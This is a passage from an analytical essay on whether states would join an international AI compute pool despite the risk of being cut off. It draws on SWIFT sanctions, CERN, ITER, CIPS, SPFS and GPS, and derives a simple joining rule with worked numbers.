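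Switzerland's position is still conditional, because the research agreement applies provisionally until both sides ratify the whole package, according to a factsheet from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA). EUbusiness (2025) reported that the EU will conclude the agreement permanently only if the wider package is complete by the end of 2028. If Swiss voters reject the package, the country's access to supercomputers could again suffer for unrelated reasons.

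Switzerland's exclusion is a closer match for the mid-sized country with the border dispute than any case in SWIFT's history. Switzerland was friendly, rich and useful, yet it lost its say in the programme for over four years. The consequences were mild, partly because it had its own large supercomputing system, Alps. Research was a small part of the negotiations, so it is impossible to tell how much the exclusion influenced the Swiss decision to settle.

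### Why some bodies held out

How a technical body responds to a demand to exclude a member may depend on what its rules allow, who has a vote, whether a host state gives an order, and how much the body needs the country's contribution.

| Case | Outcome | Route to exclusion in the rules | The country's own vote | Order from a host state | What the body stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN and Russia | Refused to act | None for sanctions | None | None | Trust in a single list of domains |
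| CERN and Russia | Excluded after 33 months | Agreement expires after notice | None | None | Money and expertise |
| ITER and Russia | Remained a member | None without Russia's consent | A veto | None | About 9 per cent of construction costs, partly in components |
| EuroHPC and Switzerland | Lost its seat, later returned | Seat depends on association with EU programmes | None on association | EU law applied directly | A partner in new machines |

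Differences in the bodies' rules fit the outcomes best. CERN and the EU had a lawful way to exclude a country and used it, while ICANN and ITER had none and excluded no one. Neither exclusion relied on a misconduct clause. Russia's agreement with CERN expired, and Switzerland no longer met a condition of membership. A government that checks a compute pool's charter only for expulsion clauses would miss both of these routes to exclusion.

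But a body that doesn't want to act can also use its rules as a convenient excuse. SWIFT cited its rules in 2014, then set them aside in 2018 under an American threat. ICANN has not faced a similar American threat over Russia, so nobody knows whether it would still follow its rules if it did.

Russia's vote clearly protected it at ITER, but a vote can't explain why ICANN refused Ukraine's request, since Russia had none there. Governments only advise ICANN, which companies, engineers and user groups help to run. A commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, treated the request as a reason to strengthen this mixed form of control rather than hand the domain system to governments. An approval authority for compute would almost certainly be made up of governments, which would make it more like CERN's council.

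The outcome also depends on who the other members are. Most of CERN's member states are European countries that had imposed sanctions on Russia, while ITER's council includes China and India, which had not. Even under majority voting, Russia might have kept its place at ITER, but it would probably have lost a vote at CERN.

Exposure to host-state law explains little about how these bodies responded, because no host ordered ICANN, CERN or ITER to exclude anyone. France applies EU sanctions to Russia and hosts ITER, but the ITER agreement subjects the project to French law only in listed fields such as safety, licensing and protection against malicious acts. By contrast, EU law and the law of the host member state govern EuroHPC's contracts with the centres that run its machines, and the EU's own court settles disputes. CERN's case shows that a body can exclude a country without an order from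 its host, so a neutral location would not have prevented the exclusion.

A body's dependence on a member may affect how quickly it acts more than whether it acts. CERN gave up Russian contributions but had more than two years to prepare. ICANN needed very little from Russia and still refused demands to act against it. ITER's members depend on one another's components, which probably protects them from exclusion, but Russia's veto alone would have been enough to prevent its removal.

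These cases can't settle which explanation is right. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but there are only four cases, and three concern the same war. At ITER, the missing expulsion clause, the veto and the dependence on Russian parts all favor the same outcome, so nobody can separate their effects. Quiet refusals and concessions also leave no public record. The cases do show that technical bodies don't always give way, but they aren't enough to estimate how likely a compute pool would be to do so.

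### Pressure on individual officials

A government that can't exclude a country through the rules can still punish the people who apply them, as American lawmakers threatened to do with SWIFT's directors. The United States went much further with the International Criminal Court, sanctioning its prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her senior colleagues in September 2020. The Biden administration lifted those sanctions in April 2021. The Trump administration sanctioned Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and had added eight judges and two deputy prosecutors by the end of that year.

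The sanctions freeze any property the officials have in the United States and forbid Americans to provide them with services. They can also keep the officials and their families out of the country. In practice their effects extend beyond the United States, as Khan found with his British bank accounts.

Despite the pressure, judges at the International Criminal Court refused Israel's request in July 2025 to withdraw the arrest warrant for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. But judges serve long fixed terms and expect powerful people to resent their rulings. An engineer who approves training runs may feel less able to resist such pressure. At ITER, for comparison, staff appointments last at most five years, and some staff are on loan from member governments and presumably hope to return to them.

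Immunity for staff would help only against some kinds of pressure. ITER's agreement grants its staff, in each member's territory, the immunities they need for their work. A similar clause for a compute pool could stop a host state from prosecuting an official who refused to suspend a member. But sanctions can bar banks and email providers from serving the official, and immunity gives her no right to those services. Immunity also binds only the states that have agreed to it, and the United States, for example, has not joined the International Criminal Court.

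ITER's agreement has a more useful provision, in which each member promises not to seek to influence the staff in the discharge of their duties. The United States is a party, so it would break that promise if it sanctioned an ITER official over a decision made in her job. A compute treaty could explicitly forbid members to sanction the pool's staff for official acts. If the United States joined, it would at least have to break a treaty to sanction an inspector as it did Khan. The partnership of bridge powers that Abecassis and colleagues propose would not have that protection, because the United States would not be a member.

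## What a state would lose, and when it would still join

A government that fears exclusion from a compute pool might still join if exclusion would do it little harm or if membership is worth a great deal. No state has ever lost access to such a pool, but economists have measured what happened to Iran and Russia when some of their banks lost access to SWIFT. Their results give a rough idea of the damage from losing a hub. A short formula can then show the highest risk of exclusion at which a state would still benefit from joining.

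### What exclusion from SWIFT cost Iran

*Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) explains that losing SWIFT is costly because trade, tourism, migrants' remittances and currency trading all depend on cross-border payments, and banks have very few other networks for arranging them. The paper does not estimate this cost. It does cite an estimate that the 1980s sanctions on apartheid South Africa, which mainly restricted investment and left its access to payments intact, cost the country less than 0.25 per cent of national output a year. But Britain and Germany, the country's two main investors, did not restrict new investment, so the low cost may have little to do with South Africa keeping its access to payments.

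Iran's losses were much larger, but SWIFT was only one cause. Early in 2012 the EU also banned imports of Iranian oil and froze the central bank's assets, while American sanctions on the bank were taking effect. Laudati and Pesaran measure sanctions pressure from newspaper reports in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021), and find that it peaked in 2011 and 2012, when the United States, the EU and the United Nations were acting together.

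*Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (Spruk, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of the combined effect. Spruk builds an artificial Iran from a weighted average of other developing economies, with weights chosen so that its income per head follows the real Iran's up to 2011. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of the sanctions. Spruk estimates that Iran's output per head was about 12 per cent below the artificial Iran's in 2012–15, and this result held after every adjustment.

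Estimates for later years are much less reliable. The standard method shows a lasting loss of about 8 per cent, but the oil price fell by more than half from 2014, and Iran depended on oil more than any of the 19 comparison countries. Oil income averaged 23 per cent of Iran's GDP before the sanctions, against 17 per cent for the next most dependent country. Once Spruk corrects for this, the loss in 2016–17 nearly disappears, and the data don't show clearly what happened after that.

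The loss of SWIFT probably accounts for much less than the full 12 per cent, because trade between Iran and the euro area fell mostly where governments had banned it. According to *The Impact of Sanctions Imposed by the European Union against Iran* (Ghodsi and Karamelikli, 2020), euro-area imports from Iran, which had been mainly oil, dropped to about $1 billion in 2013, while exports to Iran were still worth $6–7 billion. If payments had stopped, exports should have collapsed too. Machinery exports fell by more than half between 2009–11 and 2013–15, but exports of chemical products, which include medicines, fell by only about a seventh. Many goods reached Iran through Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and Iranian banks that the EU had not listed could still use SWIFT.

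*Household Welfare in Iran Under Banking Sanctions* (Khabbazan and Farzanegan, 2016) uses a simulation to separate the effects of banking sanctions from those of oil sanctions. It models banking sanctions as a surcharge on all foreign trade. Exporters receive less for their goods, importers pay more, and foreign investment shrinks by the same percentage as the surcharge. A 25 per cent surcharge lowers Iran's GDP by about 2 per cent, a 50 per cent surcharge by 8 per cent, and a 75 per cent surcharge by 14 per cent. Because the surcharges are assumed, these figures do not measure what Iran actually lost.

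The simulation is more useful for explaining how the two kinds of sanctions interact. When a country can't sell its oil, its currency usually falls, which makes its other exports cheaper and helps make up the loss. Banking sanctions interfere with this recovery because foreign customers have trouble paying for the other exports too. Iran's non-oil exports still grew by about a quarter between 2010 and 2012, but its banks were disconnected for only the last nine months of that period. *Political Agreements and Exporting Activities* (Dadpay and Tabrizy) finds that non-oil exports grew faster after the sanctions relief of 2016. That fits the simulation, but the relief lifted many other restrictions as well as reconnecting the banks.

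### What it cost Russia

Russia provides better evidence because the EU disconnected some Russian banks and left others on the network. The war and the other sanctions affect both groups, so researchers can compare them.

Those other sanctions were very large. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Western governments banned exports that had made up 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. They also restricted purchases of Russian oil. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) reports that Russia's seaborne crude exports to the sanctioning countries fell by about 91 per cent in the year after the EU embargo and the G7 price cap. Other buyers took so much more that the total volume barely changed.

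Exclusion from SWIFT cut payments both to and from the disconnected Russian banks by an estimated 99.9 per cent, according to *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024). The paper compares the accounts of sanctioned and unsanctioned Russian banks, using confidential daily records from TARGET2, then the euro area's main system for settling large payments between banks. It estimates separate effects for exclusion from SWIFT, an asset freeze, and a ban on raising money in EU capital markets, and exclusion from SWIFT had the largest effect. Payments had already dropped by about 99 per cent between the announcement and the disconnection. The banks could still have sent instructions by secure fax, but evidently hardly any euro payments went that way.

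The companies that used these banks lost much less. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei used Russian customs records, which name the bank behind most transactions in 2016 and 2017. Nearly 90 per cent of the time, a firm used only one bank for its trade with a given country, and firms seldom changed banks. Jiao and Wei therefore assigned each firm to its main bank in 2017 and followed its trade from January 2020 to December 2023. They compared firms at disconnected banks with firms at other banks that traded the same product with the same country in the same month. A Western ban on a product would affect both groups alike, so it would not explain a difference between them.

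They estimated separate effects for the seven banks disconnected in March 2022, the three added in June, and the Western banks that announced they were leaving Russia, mostly without any government ordering them to.

| Change in trade tied to the affected banks | All imports | Imports from the West | Other imports | All exports | Exports to the West | Other exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
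| SWIFT, March 2022 | −16% | −24% | −8% | −5% | −19% | 0% |
| SWIFT, June 2022 | −17% | −37% | +6% | −9% | −17% | −7% |
| Withdrawal of Western banks | −41% | −49% | −27% | −15% | −23% | −13% |

Payments through the disconnected banks fell by nearly 100 per cent, but imports by their former customers fell by about a sixth, so many firms must have found another way to pay. They could move to a bank that was still connected or settle in Chinese yuan. Jiao and Wei show that using yuan weakened the effect on trade with non-Western countries. The damage was mainly to firms that gave up foreign trade altogether. The June round, for example, reduced the number of importing firms by about 13 per cent. By 2026, according to the analysis site Re: Russia, alternative payment channels were handling more than $700 billion of Russian trade "with relative success".

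Jiao and Wei's estimates for separate trading partners add up to about $26 billion of lost imports a year from the two SWIFT rounds and about $40 billion from the departure of Western banks. These sums are rough because the estimates compare firms at affected banks with firms at other banks. Russia as a whole lost less than the sums suggest if firms at other banks took over some of the lost business, and more if the sanctions hurt those firms too.

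There is good evidence that sanctions also hurt unsanctioned banks. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) studies correspondent banks, the foreign banks through which a bank makes payments abroad. It covers sanctions on banks in general, not only exclusion from SWIFT. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, 87 per cent of sanctioned banks had a correspondent for dollar payments before they were sanctioned and only 28 per cent did afterwards. Those that kept access to dollars typically needed about a third more intermediaries to reach banks in their main trading partners. In Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar, unsanctioned banks also lost Western correspondents, probably because the correspondents feared future penalties or found the legal checks too expensive.

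Companies' voluntary departures from Russia did more damage to trade than the SWIFT bans did. If a compute pool suspended a state, commercial cloud companies might likewise stop serving that state before any government told them to. They might also drop its universities along with the ministry the pool had suspended.

### Losing compute instead of payments

A member that ran its daily services in the pool would lose them as soon as it was denied access. Companies whose Russian bank was cut off had several days' warning and could move to another one. A hospital could switch as easily only if somebody had already installed a substitute model on other chips.

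A state may keep the trained model if it has a copy of the weights, the numbers that training adjusted. With enough chips, engineers could probably restore a service within days or weeks. But members can hold copies only if the pool allows it, and the pool has a safety reason to refuse, since thieves could steal the files and anyone who has them can try to remove the model's safeguards. Members of the Oxford partnership would presumably have copies, but a state cut off by the IOCCR would probably have no model to run. It might also lose its data, as Nayara said it did when Microsoft suspended its services.

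Training would stop as well. Developers regularly save a model's state during training so they can resume after a fault, and a suspended member could in principle continue from its last saved copy. But it would need a cluster of roughly the same size to do so in reasonable time.

The cost of rebuilding depends on what the state wants to restore. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 20,000 of them would cost about $625 million. A mid-sized country that wanted to restore only its inference could afford that, plus the building and the power supply. Frontier training would be much harder to afford, since Abecassis and colleagues expect the necessary cluster to cost over $20 billion by 2028. In both cases the state would have to find a willing seller, train new engineers or rehire those it let go when it joined, and connect the site to the grid, which could take years. In the meantime,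 the models it can run would fall further behind everyone else's.

For most countries today, losing AI services would do less harm than losing foreign payments, because most businesses could still operate without AI. That could change a lot over the life of a treaty. A member that had moved its AI work into the pool would become dependent sooner than others.

Whether a suspended pool member could replace its lost compute could depend more on law than on technology. A Russian importer whose bank lost SWIFT could lawfully go to another bank in Russia, and in an open market a suspended member could likewise rent chips from a commercial provider. But a treaty that bans private clusters above a low limit, such as the 16 chips in the MIRI draft, removes that option. Any substitute big enough to matter would have to be approved and supervised under the system that had suspended the member. If the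 member built a secret data centre, it would break the treaty and give the others a lawful reason to punish it. If it left the treaty, it would have to wait out the notice period and then buy chips as an outsider, and the treaty discourages its members from supplying outsiders.

The member would therefore have to go without or break the agreement, even if it had done nothing wrong before. It would be closer to the position of the disconnected Russian banks, whose euro payments fell by 99.9 per cent, than to that of their customers, who lost about a sixth of their imports. A treaty could avoid this by letting a suspended member run declared chips at home under inspection, so the danger comes from how such a ban is written, not from supervision itself.

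### A rule for joining

The decision to join depends on five quantities:

- B is the yearly value of membership, after fees.
- A is the yearly value of the outside option, what the state could do for itself without the pool.
- p is the chance in any year that the pool cuts the state off.
- L is the switching loss, the one-off cost of being cut off and having to rebuild.
- r is the discount rate, which makes money next year worth a little less than money now.

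If the state never joins, it gets A every year for ever. At a discount rate r, that stream is worth A/r today. A state that joins and is then cut off goes back to its outside option but pays the switching loss first, so from that point its prospects are worth

X = A/r − L.

Call the value of being a member V. An asset worth V ought to yield rV a year. Membership yields B, but each year there is also a chance p that its value changes from V to X. So

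rV = B + p(X − V).

The state is indifferent when membership is worth exactly as much as staying out, that is, when V = A/r. The left side of the equation is then A. On the right, X − V is −L, because the two A/r terms cancel. This leaves A = B − pL, so joining pays if

B − A > pL.

In words, the yearly gain from membership has to exceed the yearly chance of a cut-off multiplied by the loss a cut-off would cause. This condition does not depend on the discount rate, which is useful because governments disagree about that rate.

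The same equation gives the most that a coercer could extract. A member threatened with immediate cut-off would give up anything worth less than V − X, the difference between staying in and being thrown out. Subtracting rX from both sides of the equation and rearranging gives

V − X = (B − A + rL)/(r + p).

This assumes that the member believes the threat and expects the coercer to leave it alone afterwards, apart from the usual yearly risk p. If it expected another demand next month, it would concede less.

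### The rule in numbers

Suppose that membership is worth B = $10 billion a year and the outside option A = $6 billion, that a cut-off would cost L = $40 billion, and that r and p are both 5 per cent. These figures are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. Nobody has measured them for a compute pool.

The yearly gain from membership is 10 − 6 = 4. The expected yearly loss from a cut-off is 0.05 × 40 = 2, so the state should join. Joining remains worthwhile until the yearly chance of a cut-off, p, reaches 4/40, or 10 per cent. Staying out is worth 6/0.05 = 120 and membership is worth 140, so the state gains 20 by joining. If it were then cut off, it would be left with 120 − 40 = 80. A coercer could therefore demand concessions worth up to 140 − 80 = 60, three times what the state gained by joining.

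A switching loss of $40 billion is large for a mid-sized country. Chips alone would cost far less, so the loss would have to include a frontier training cluster or several years of disruption to services that had come to depend on the pool. It equals 4 per cent of one year's output for a country with a $1 trillion economy. Iran lost about 12 per cent in each of four years, but from all the sanctions against it combined.

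The state could also pay for a reserve of chips at home and copies of the models it most depends on. Suppose the reserve costs 1 a year and halves the switching loss to 20. Membership is then worth only 9 a year, but the highest acceptable risk rises to 3/20, or 15 per cent, and the most a coercer could demand falls to 40. At p = 5 per cent, the reserve saves as much as it costs, because 0.05 × 20 = 1, and membership is worth 140 with or without it. A government that looked only at the average outcome would therefore be indifferent to the reserve, but one worried about blackmail should buy it, because it reduces the government's exposure by a third at no net cost.

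Suppose the treaty's members refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and the outside option falls from 6 to 3. Without a reserve, the state should now accept a risk of up to 7/40, or 17.5 per cent. Denying chips to outsiders makes joining more attractive only by making staying out much worse. The state's membership is worth 110 instead of 140, and a coercer could demand up to 90.

The switching loss would probably rise too, because a member that was cut off would also need chips that nobody would sell it. If L doubled to 80, the limit would fall to 7/80, or 8.75 per cent, which is lower than it was before the treaty denied outsiders anything. With these figures, denying outsiders chips encourages the state to join only while L stays below 70.

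| Illustrative case | B | A | L | Highest p at which joining pays | Value of membership at p = 5% | Value of staying out | Most a coercer could demand at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 | 6 | 40 | 10% | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| With a reserve | 9 | 6 | 20 | 15% | 140 | 120 | 40 |
| Outsiders denied chips | 10 | 3 | 40 | 17.5% | 110 | 60 | 90 |
| Outsiders denied chips, switching loss doubled | 10 | 3 | 80 | 8.75% | 90 | 60 | 110 |

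### How large p might be

SWIFT's record gives a very rough starting point for p. Since March 2012, governments have had banks disconnected in four countries because of those countries' own conduct: Iran, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. The North Korean case resembles the suspension of Iranian banks in 2018. Cipriani and colleagues recount that in 2017 Belgium stopped SWIFT from serving North Korean banks under UN sanctions. A week later SWIFT also disconnected the country's remaining banks, though no Belgian or EU law required it to. SWIFT said the banks had failed to meet its operating criteria but did not explain how.

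Four countries out of about 200 in nearly 15 years is a rate of a little over 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate almost any state would join, since the expected loss in the basic case would be about $0.05 billion a year against a gain of $4 billion. But the risk differs widely between countries. If only ten countries were ever on bad enough terms with the United States or the EU to be plausible targets, their rate would be nearly 3 per cent a year. Ten is a guess, and four cases are too few for a precise estimate.

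Both rates also leave out threats that worked. A coercer that gets what it wants doesn't need to cut anyone off, so its success may never be recorded. In the formula, a member that makes concessions worth the full V − X to avoid a cut-off loses exactly as much as one that is cut off. So p ought to cover the chance of a credible threat as well as an actual cut-off, and the joining rule stays the same. A coercer will often settle for smaller concessions, but it may also make threats much more often than it carries them out. SWIFT has had only a handful of disconnections, while Cipriani and colleagues count 257 new sanctions episodes of all kinds in the 2010s, up from 52 in the 1950s.

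### Who would stay out

The states with the highest p are the rivals of the pool's dominant members. Suppose two states each gain 4 a year from membership compared with the outside option, and each would lose 40 if cut off. An ally of the dominant members, with a p of 1 per cent, expects to lose 0.4 a year and readily joins. A rival with a p of 15 per cent expects to lose 6 a year and stays out. A reserve on the terms above would only just make the rival indifferent between joining and staying out.

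This is a serious problem for an agreement on AI safety. Most allies of the leading powers are unlikely to train a dangerous model in defiance of them. A rival with its own chips and engineers might, and an agreement it refuses to join gives little protection against it. A pool with dozens of members could look successful and still lack the few states whose membership matters most.

The rivals' decision is less hopeless than it looks from these numbers, because a large rival may be able to negotiate a lower p for itself. The MIRI draft gives China that kind of protection through a veto, but smaller rivals of the United States would have to rely on China to use its veto on their behalf.

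A large rival also has more to gain from joining. If an agreement prevents a catastrophe, every country benefits, including those that stayed out. This benefit hardly affects a small state's decision, because the agreement will go ahead whether or not that state joins, so the benefit counts equally in B and A. But if the agreement would fail without China, China gets the benefit only by joining, and a government that took the danger seriously would accept a much higher p. The rivals most likely to stay out are therefore mid-sized ones, with enough compute to cause trouble but not enough for the agreement to depend on them.

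A rival can also reduce L by keeping most of its chips at home. With L = 20 and no extra cost, a state with p = 15 per cent expects to lose 3 a year and joins. This arrangement suits the MIRI draft but not the IOCCR, which would have to choose between full control over its friends' chips and partial control over everyone's.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, but p can jump after an election or a war. Suppose the state in the basic case joins when p is 5 per cent, and p rises to 20 per cent a few years later. Its membership is now worth 104, less than the 120 it would have had by staying out. But if leaving costs as much as being cut off, the state would have only 80 after it left, so it stays. It would leave only if an orderly departure cost less than 16. Governments should therefore consider the worst relations they expect to have with the dominant members over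 the life of the treaty, not only this year's.

A state's own choices also affect p. The more a state stands to lose, the more other members can extract by threatening it, and the more tempted they are to do so. A reserve may therefore lower p as well as L, in which case the figures above understate the reserve's value. But a large reserve might raise p if it made other members suspect that the state was preparing to cheat.

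Assuming that a cut-off is permanent is too pessimistic in many cases. SWIFT reconnected many of the Iranian banks after almost four years, and Anthropic restored its models after 19 days. A state that expected a short cut-off would wait instead of rebuilding, and would lose a fraction of L. But it may not know at the start how long the cut-off will last.

The rule also treats a 5 per cent chance of losing 40 as equal to a certain loss of 2. An insurer with thousands of customers can reason like that, but a government has only one country and may not survive a year in which the hospitals' systems fail. It will probably demand a larger margin than the rule requires.

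Governments also care about things that are hard to quantify. Whatever the value of p, some would refuse to let foreigners approve their research, out of pride or because the work is military. But a government that feared an uncontrolled AI race more than it feared Washington or Beijing might join even if p were well above the limit.

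## What states did after seeing others cut off

The joining rule shows how much risk a state should accept, but governments don't have to follow it. Since 2012 they have watched other countries lose access to payment systems and, more recently, to AI. Almost none have left the shared systems, though some should have by now if cut-offs drive states out. Most carried on as before, and those with money and a strong reason to worry built their own systems while continuing to use the shared ones.

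### Russia's SPFS

Russia began its own messaging network in 2014, the year British and European politicians proposed disconnecting Russian banks from SWIFT. The Bank of Russia tested the Financial Messaging System, known by its Russian initials SPFS, that year and brought it into full operation in 2017, according to TASS's *Russian SWIFT counterpart already has 150 non-residents from 16 countries*. Banks can write SPFS messages in SWIFT's format, but the messages don't travel over SWIFT's channels, so the EU can't stop them by giving orders to SWIFT, which is a Belgian company.

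Inside Russia the system has worked well, and a Russian bank without SWIFT can still deal with other Russian banks. In April 2024 the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, told parliament that SPFS carried more than 98 per cent of domestic financial messages, according to TASS's *Almost 100% of financial transactions inside Russia go through domestic SWIFT equivalent*.

SPFS is much less useful abroad. Interfax's *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025) reported that it had 177 foreign participants from 24 countries at the end of 2024. The Bank of Russia itself says the system is effective only between institutions that already have correspondent relations. If a bank in Frankfurt has closed its Russian partner's account, a new way to exchange messages doesn't help. This is probably one reason the disconnected banks' euro payments fell by 99.9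 per cent in 2022, although SPFS had been fully running for about five years.

SPFS membership fell from 584 in 2024 to 579 at the end of 2025 and 573 in mid-2026, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). Traffic fell by 11 per cent in 2025, which the central bank attributes to several large banks temporarily exchanging messages through another of its systems. Western governments have also made membership risky. In June 2024 the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using SPFS, and that November the US Treasury warned that it might treat joining as a "red flag". The EU has since penalised banks in other countries for connecting, so a foreign bank that joins SPFS as insurance against losing Western payments can now lose them by joining.

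In October 2026 President Vladimir Putin was still urging African countries to adopt SPFS and other alternatives, which he said would protect payments from political interference, according to Interfax's *РФ призвала Африку переходить к альтернативным механизмам передачи фининформации* (2026). He also called for Russian and African banks to open branches in each other's countries. Russia has allowed foreign banks to open branches since September 2025, but none has yet done so.

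### China's CIPS

China's central bank launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015. SWIFT and SPFS only carry messages, whereas CIPS has its own messaging service and also moves yuan between banks' accounts. Fewer than 200 banks, the direct participants, hold accounts in the system, and other banks go through one of them. For example, a bank in Nairobi that wants to pay a supplier in Shanghai sends an instruction to a direct participant, which makes the payment. The Nairobi bank normally sends that instruction over SWIFT, so if it lost access to SWIFT, it would have to find another way to reach CIPS.

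CIPS has grown quickly. It started with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants, China Daily reports. By the end of March 2026 it had 194 direct and 1,597 indirect participants, according to FXC Intelligence (2026), a firm that analyses cross-border payments. Average daily payments rose from about 385 billion yuan in March 2022 to 920 billion in March 2026, then fell to 674 billion in May.

Some of this growth looks like a response to sanctions. FXC Intelligence links the peak in March 2026 to the American attacks on Iran, after which demand for yuan in the oil trade reportedly rose and Washington renewed its threats against countries helping Iran. But China also trades heavily with other countries and has spent years promoting its currency, so CIPS would probably have grown without sanctions.

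It is hard to say how much CIPS still depends on SWIFT. In 2022, SWIFT messages accompanied an estimated 80 per cent of CIPS payments. Steil, in *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, argues that this share has fallen, because only direct participants can use CIPS's own messages and their number has grown from 139 to 193 since 2024. He also notes that the yuan's share of payments over SWIFT has dropped while CIPS payments have risen, which suggests that messages have moved from SWIFT to CIPS. This inference is reasonable but doesn't give an updated figure, and FXC Intelligence says that CIPS still relies on SWIFT for a large proportion of transactions.

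China itself stayed in SWIFT. In *Sanctions, SWIFT, and China’s Cross-Border Interbank Payments System* (2022), the economist Barry Eichengreen noted that Chinese banks used SWIFT even to send payment instructions to their own foreign branches. He thought that banks elsewhere might join CIPS as a contingency plan, even if they had little use for it yet. Joining would give a bank some protection from the US government but leave it more exposed to the Chinese government. China's central bank supervises CIPS and can see who pays whom, and participants have to enforce China's capital controls.

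### Europe's INSTEX

After the United States reimposed its sanctions on Iran in 2018, France, Germany and Britain tried a narrower remedy. In 2019 they set up INSTEX, a company intended to let European firms trade with Iran without bank payments into or out of the country. If a German company sold medicine to Iran and an Italian company bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller through INSTEX, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio grower through a matching body in Iran.

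Ten European governments eventually owned INSTEX, but it completed only one transaction, the sale of about €500,000 worth of medicine for blood conditions, in March 2020, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. The shareholders voted to dissolve it on 9 March 2023. In a joint statement published by the UK government, *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), the three founders blamed Iran for deliberately blocking every later proposal. Iran's foreign ministry replied that Europe was covering up its failure to become financially independent of the United States, according to Financial Tribune's *Europe’s Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*.

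Both accusations may be fair, but INSTEX also needed trade in both directions, and European purchases of Iranian oil had ended in 2019 after Washington cancelled its sanctions waivers. That left few European payments for Iranian goods to offset European exports to Iran. Most large European companies feared losing their American customers, and INSTEX couldn't protect them from that, so they left Iran and kept using SWIFT.

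### Why most banks stayed in SWIFT

SWIFT kept growing after it disconnected the Russian banks. Its average daily traffic rose 19 per cent, from 44.8 million messages in 2022 to 53.3 million in 2024, according to its *Monthly FIN traffic evolution*. Traffic grew by a double-digit percentage again in 2025 and reached a record of over 68 million messages in one day, according to SWIFT's *A year of shared progress* (2025). By 2024 SWIFT connected more than 11,500 institutions in 224 countries and territories, by its own count. CIPS has less than a sixth as many participants, and SPFS has about a twentieth.

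These totals may not capture every shift away from SWIFT, because a bank can keep its SWIFT connection while sending more of its yuan payments through CIPS. But they rule out any large departure so far.

Ballis (2025), in *Geopolitical Tensions and Financial Networks*, offers a model of why users stay in a network even if they expect sanctions. A user chooses between an efficient network that exposes it to sanctions and a safer but less efficient rival. The old network has two advantages. It works better, by an amount ε, as long as the user keeps its access. It also has more users, which is worth θD to each of them. Here D is the old network's share of all users minus the rival's share, and θ is how much a user benefits from the presence of others. If sanctions hit, the user forgoes ε and also suffers a loss L. With a probability p of sanctions, and leaving aside anything the user could spend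 to reduce that probability, staying is better than leaving by

θD + (1 − p)ε − pL.

Setting this to zero gives the risk above which the user should switch:

p* = (ε + θD)/(ε + L).

As an illustration, the values here are ε = 0.1, θ = 0.5 and L = 2. If 90 per cent of users are in the old network and 10 per cent in the rival, D is 0.8 and p* is 0.5/2.1, or about 24 per cent. If users are split evenly, D is zero and p* is 0.1/2.1, or about 5 per cent. A bank facing a 15 per cent risk should therefore stay in the first case and leave in the second, though its own risk is the same. This is why Ballis expects that a migration, if one starts, could be sudden.

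As evidence, he reports that the yuan's share of Russian export invoices rose from under 3 per cent to over 30 per cent within two years of the 2022 sanctions, and that Saudi Arabia discussed selling oil to China for yuan. But these examples are mostly about which currency is used, and banks can send yuan payments over SWIFT. They show that governments and companies are preparing alternatives, but not that SWIFT is close to a tipping point.

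### Satellite navigation and the stories about GPS

Satellite navigation is a useful comparison because building a rival system costs billions, as it would for compute. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals and sends nothing back, so the United States has no user accounts to close. It can degrade the civilian signal for everyone, jam it in one area, or reserve the encrypted military signal for its own forces and chosen allies.

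Two popular stories about Washington denying GPS to a particular country rest on later recollections, and no published American record seems to confirm either. Indian newspapers often repeat that Washington refused India GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. In 2009 a retired Chinese officer told a Hong Kong newspaper that China had lost track of two missiles near Taiwan in 1996, and blamed an American interruption of the signal. Even if it happened, the 1996 incident can't be why China started its own system, BeiDou, because work on the first generation began in 1994.

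A less dramatic kind of denial is well documented. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. When President Clinton ended the practice, he said that the United States had shown it could deny GPS regionally if its security was at risk. In 2007 the Bush administration announced that future satellites would not be able to add the errors. Published US policy therefore gave European and Chinese planners enough reason to worry, even without a secret incident.

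The EU justified Galileo, its own system, partly by pointing to this dependence. When the European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, it argued that Europe should not rely on signals under foreign military control for essential services. It also wanted European industry to have a share of the market. In 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without Galileo Europe would become a vassal of the United States. China's government gave broader reasons for BeiDou in a 2016 white paper, citing national security and economic and social development. Galileo began its first services in 2016, after much delay, and had cost around €10 billion by 2020. BeiDou became global in 2020.

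The United States first opposed Galileo, mainly because its signals might have overlapped with GPS's new military signal. In 2004 it and the European Union agreed to keep the sensitive signals apart and make the civilian ones compatible. GPS and Galileo now share a civilian frequency, and the newer BeiDou satellites use it too, so one antenna can receive all three. Adding another system to a phone costs very little and improves its accuracy in cities, where buildings block part of the sky. Most new phones use several systems at once, and their owners don't need to know which ones.

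Users therefore never had to choose between systems. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, receivers kept using GPS, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. Each system now backs up the others, although states never arranged this by treaty.

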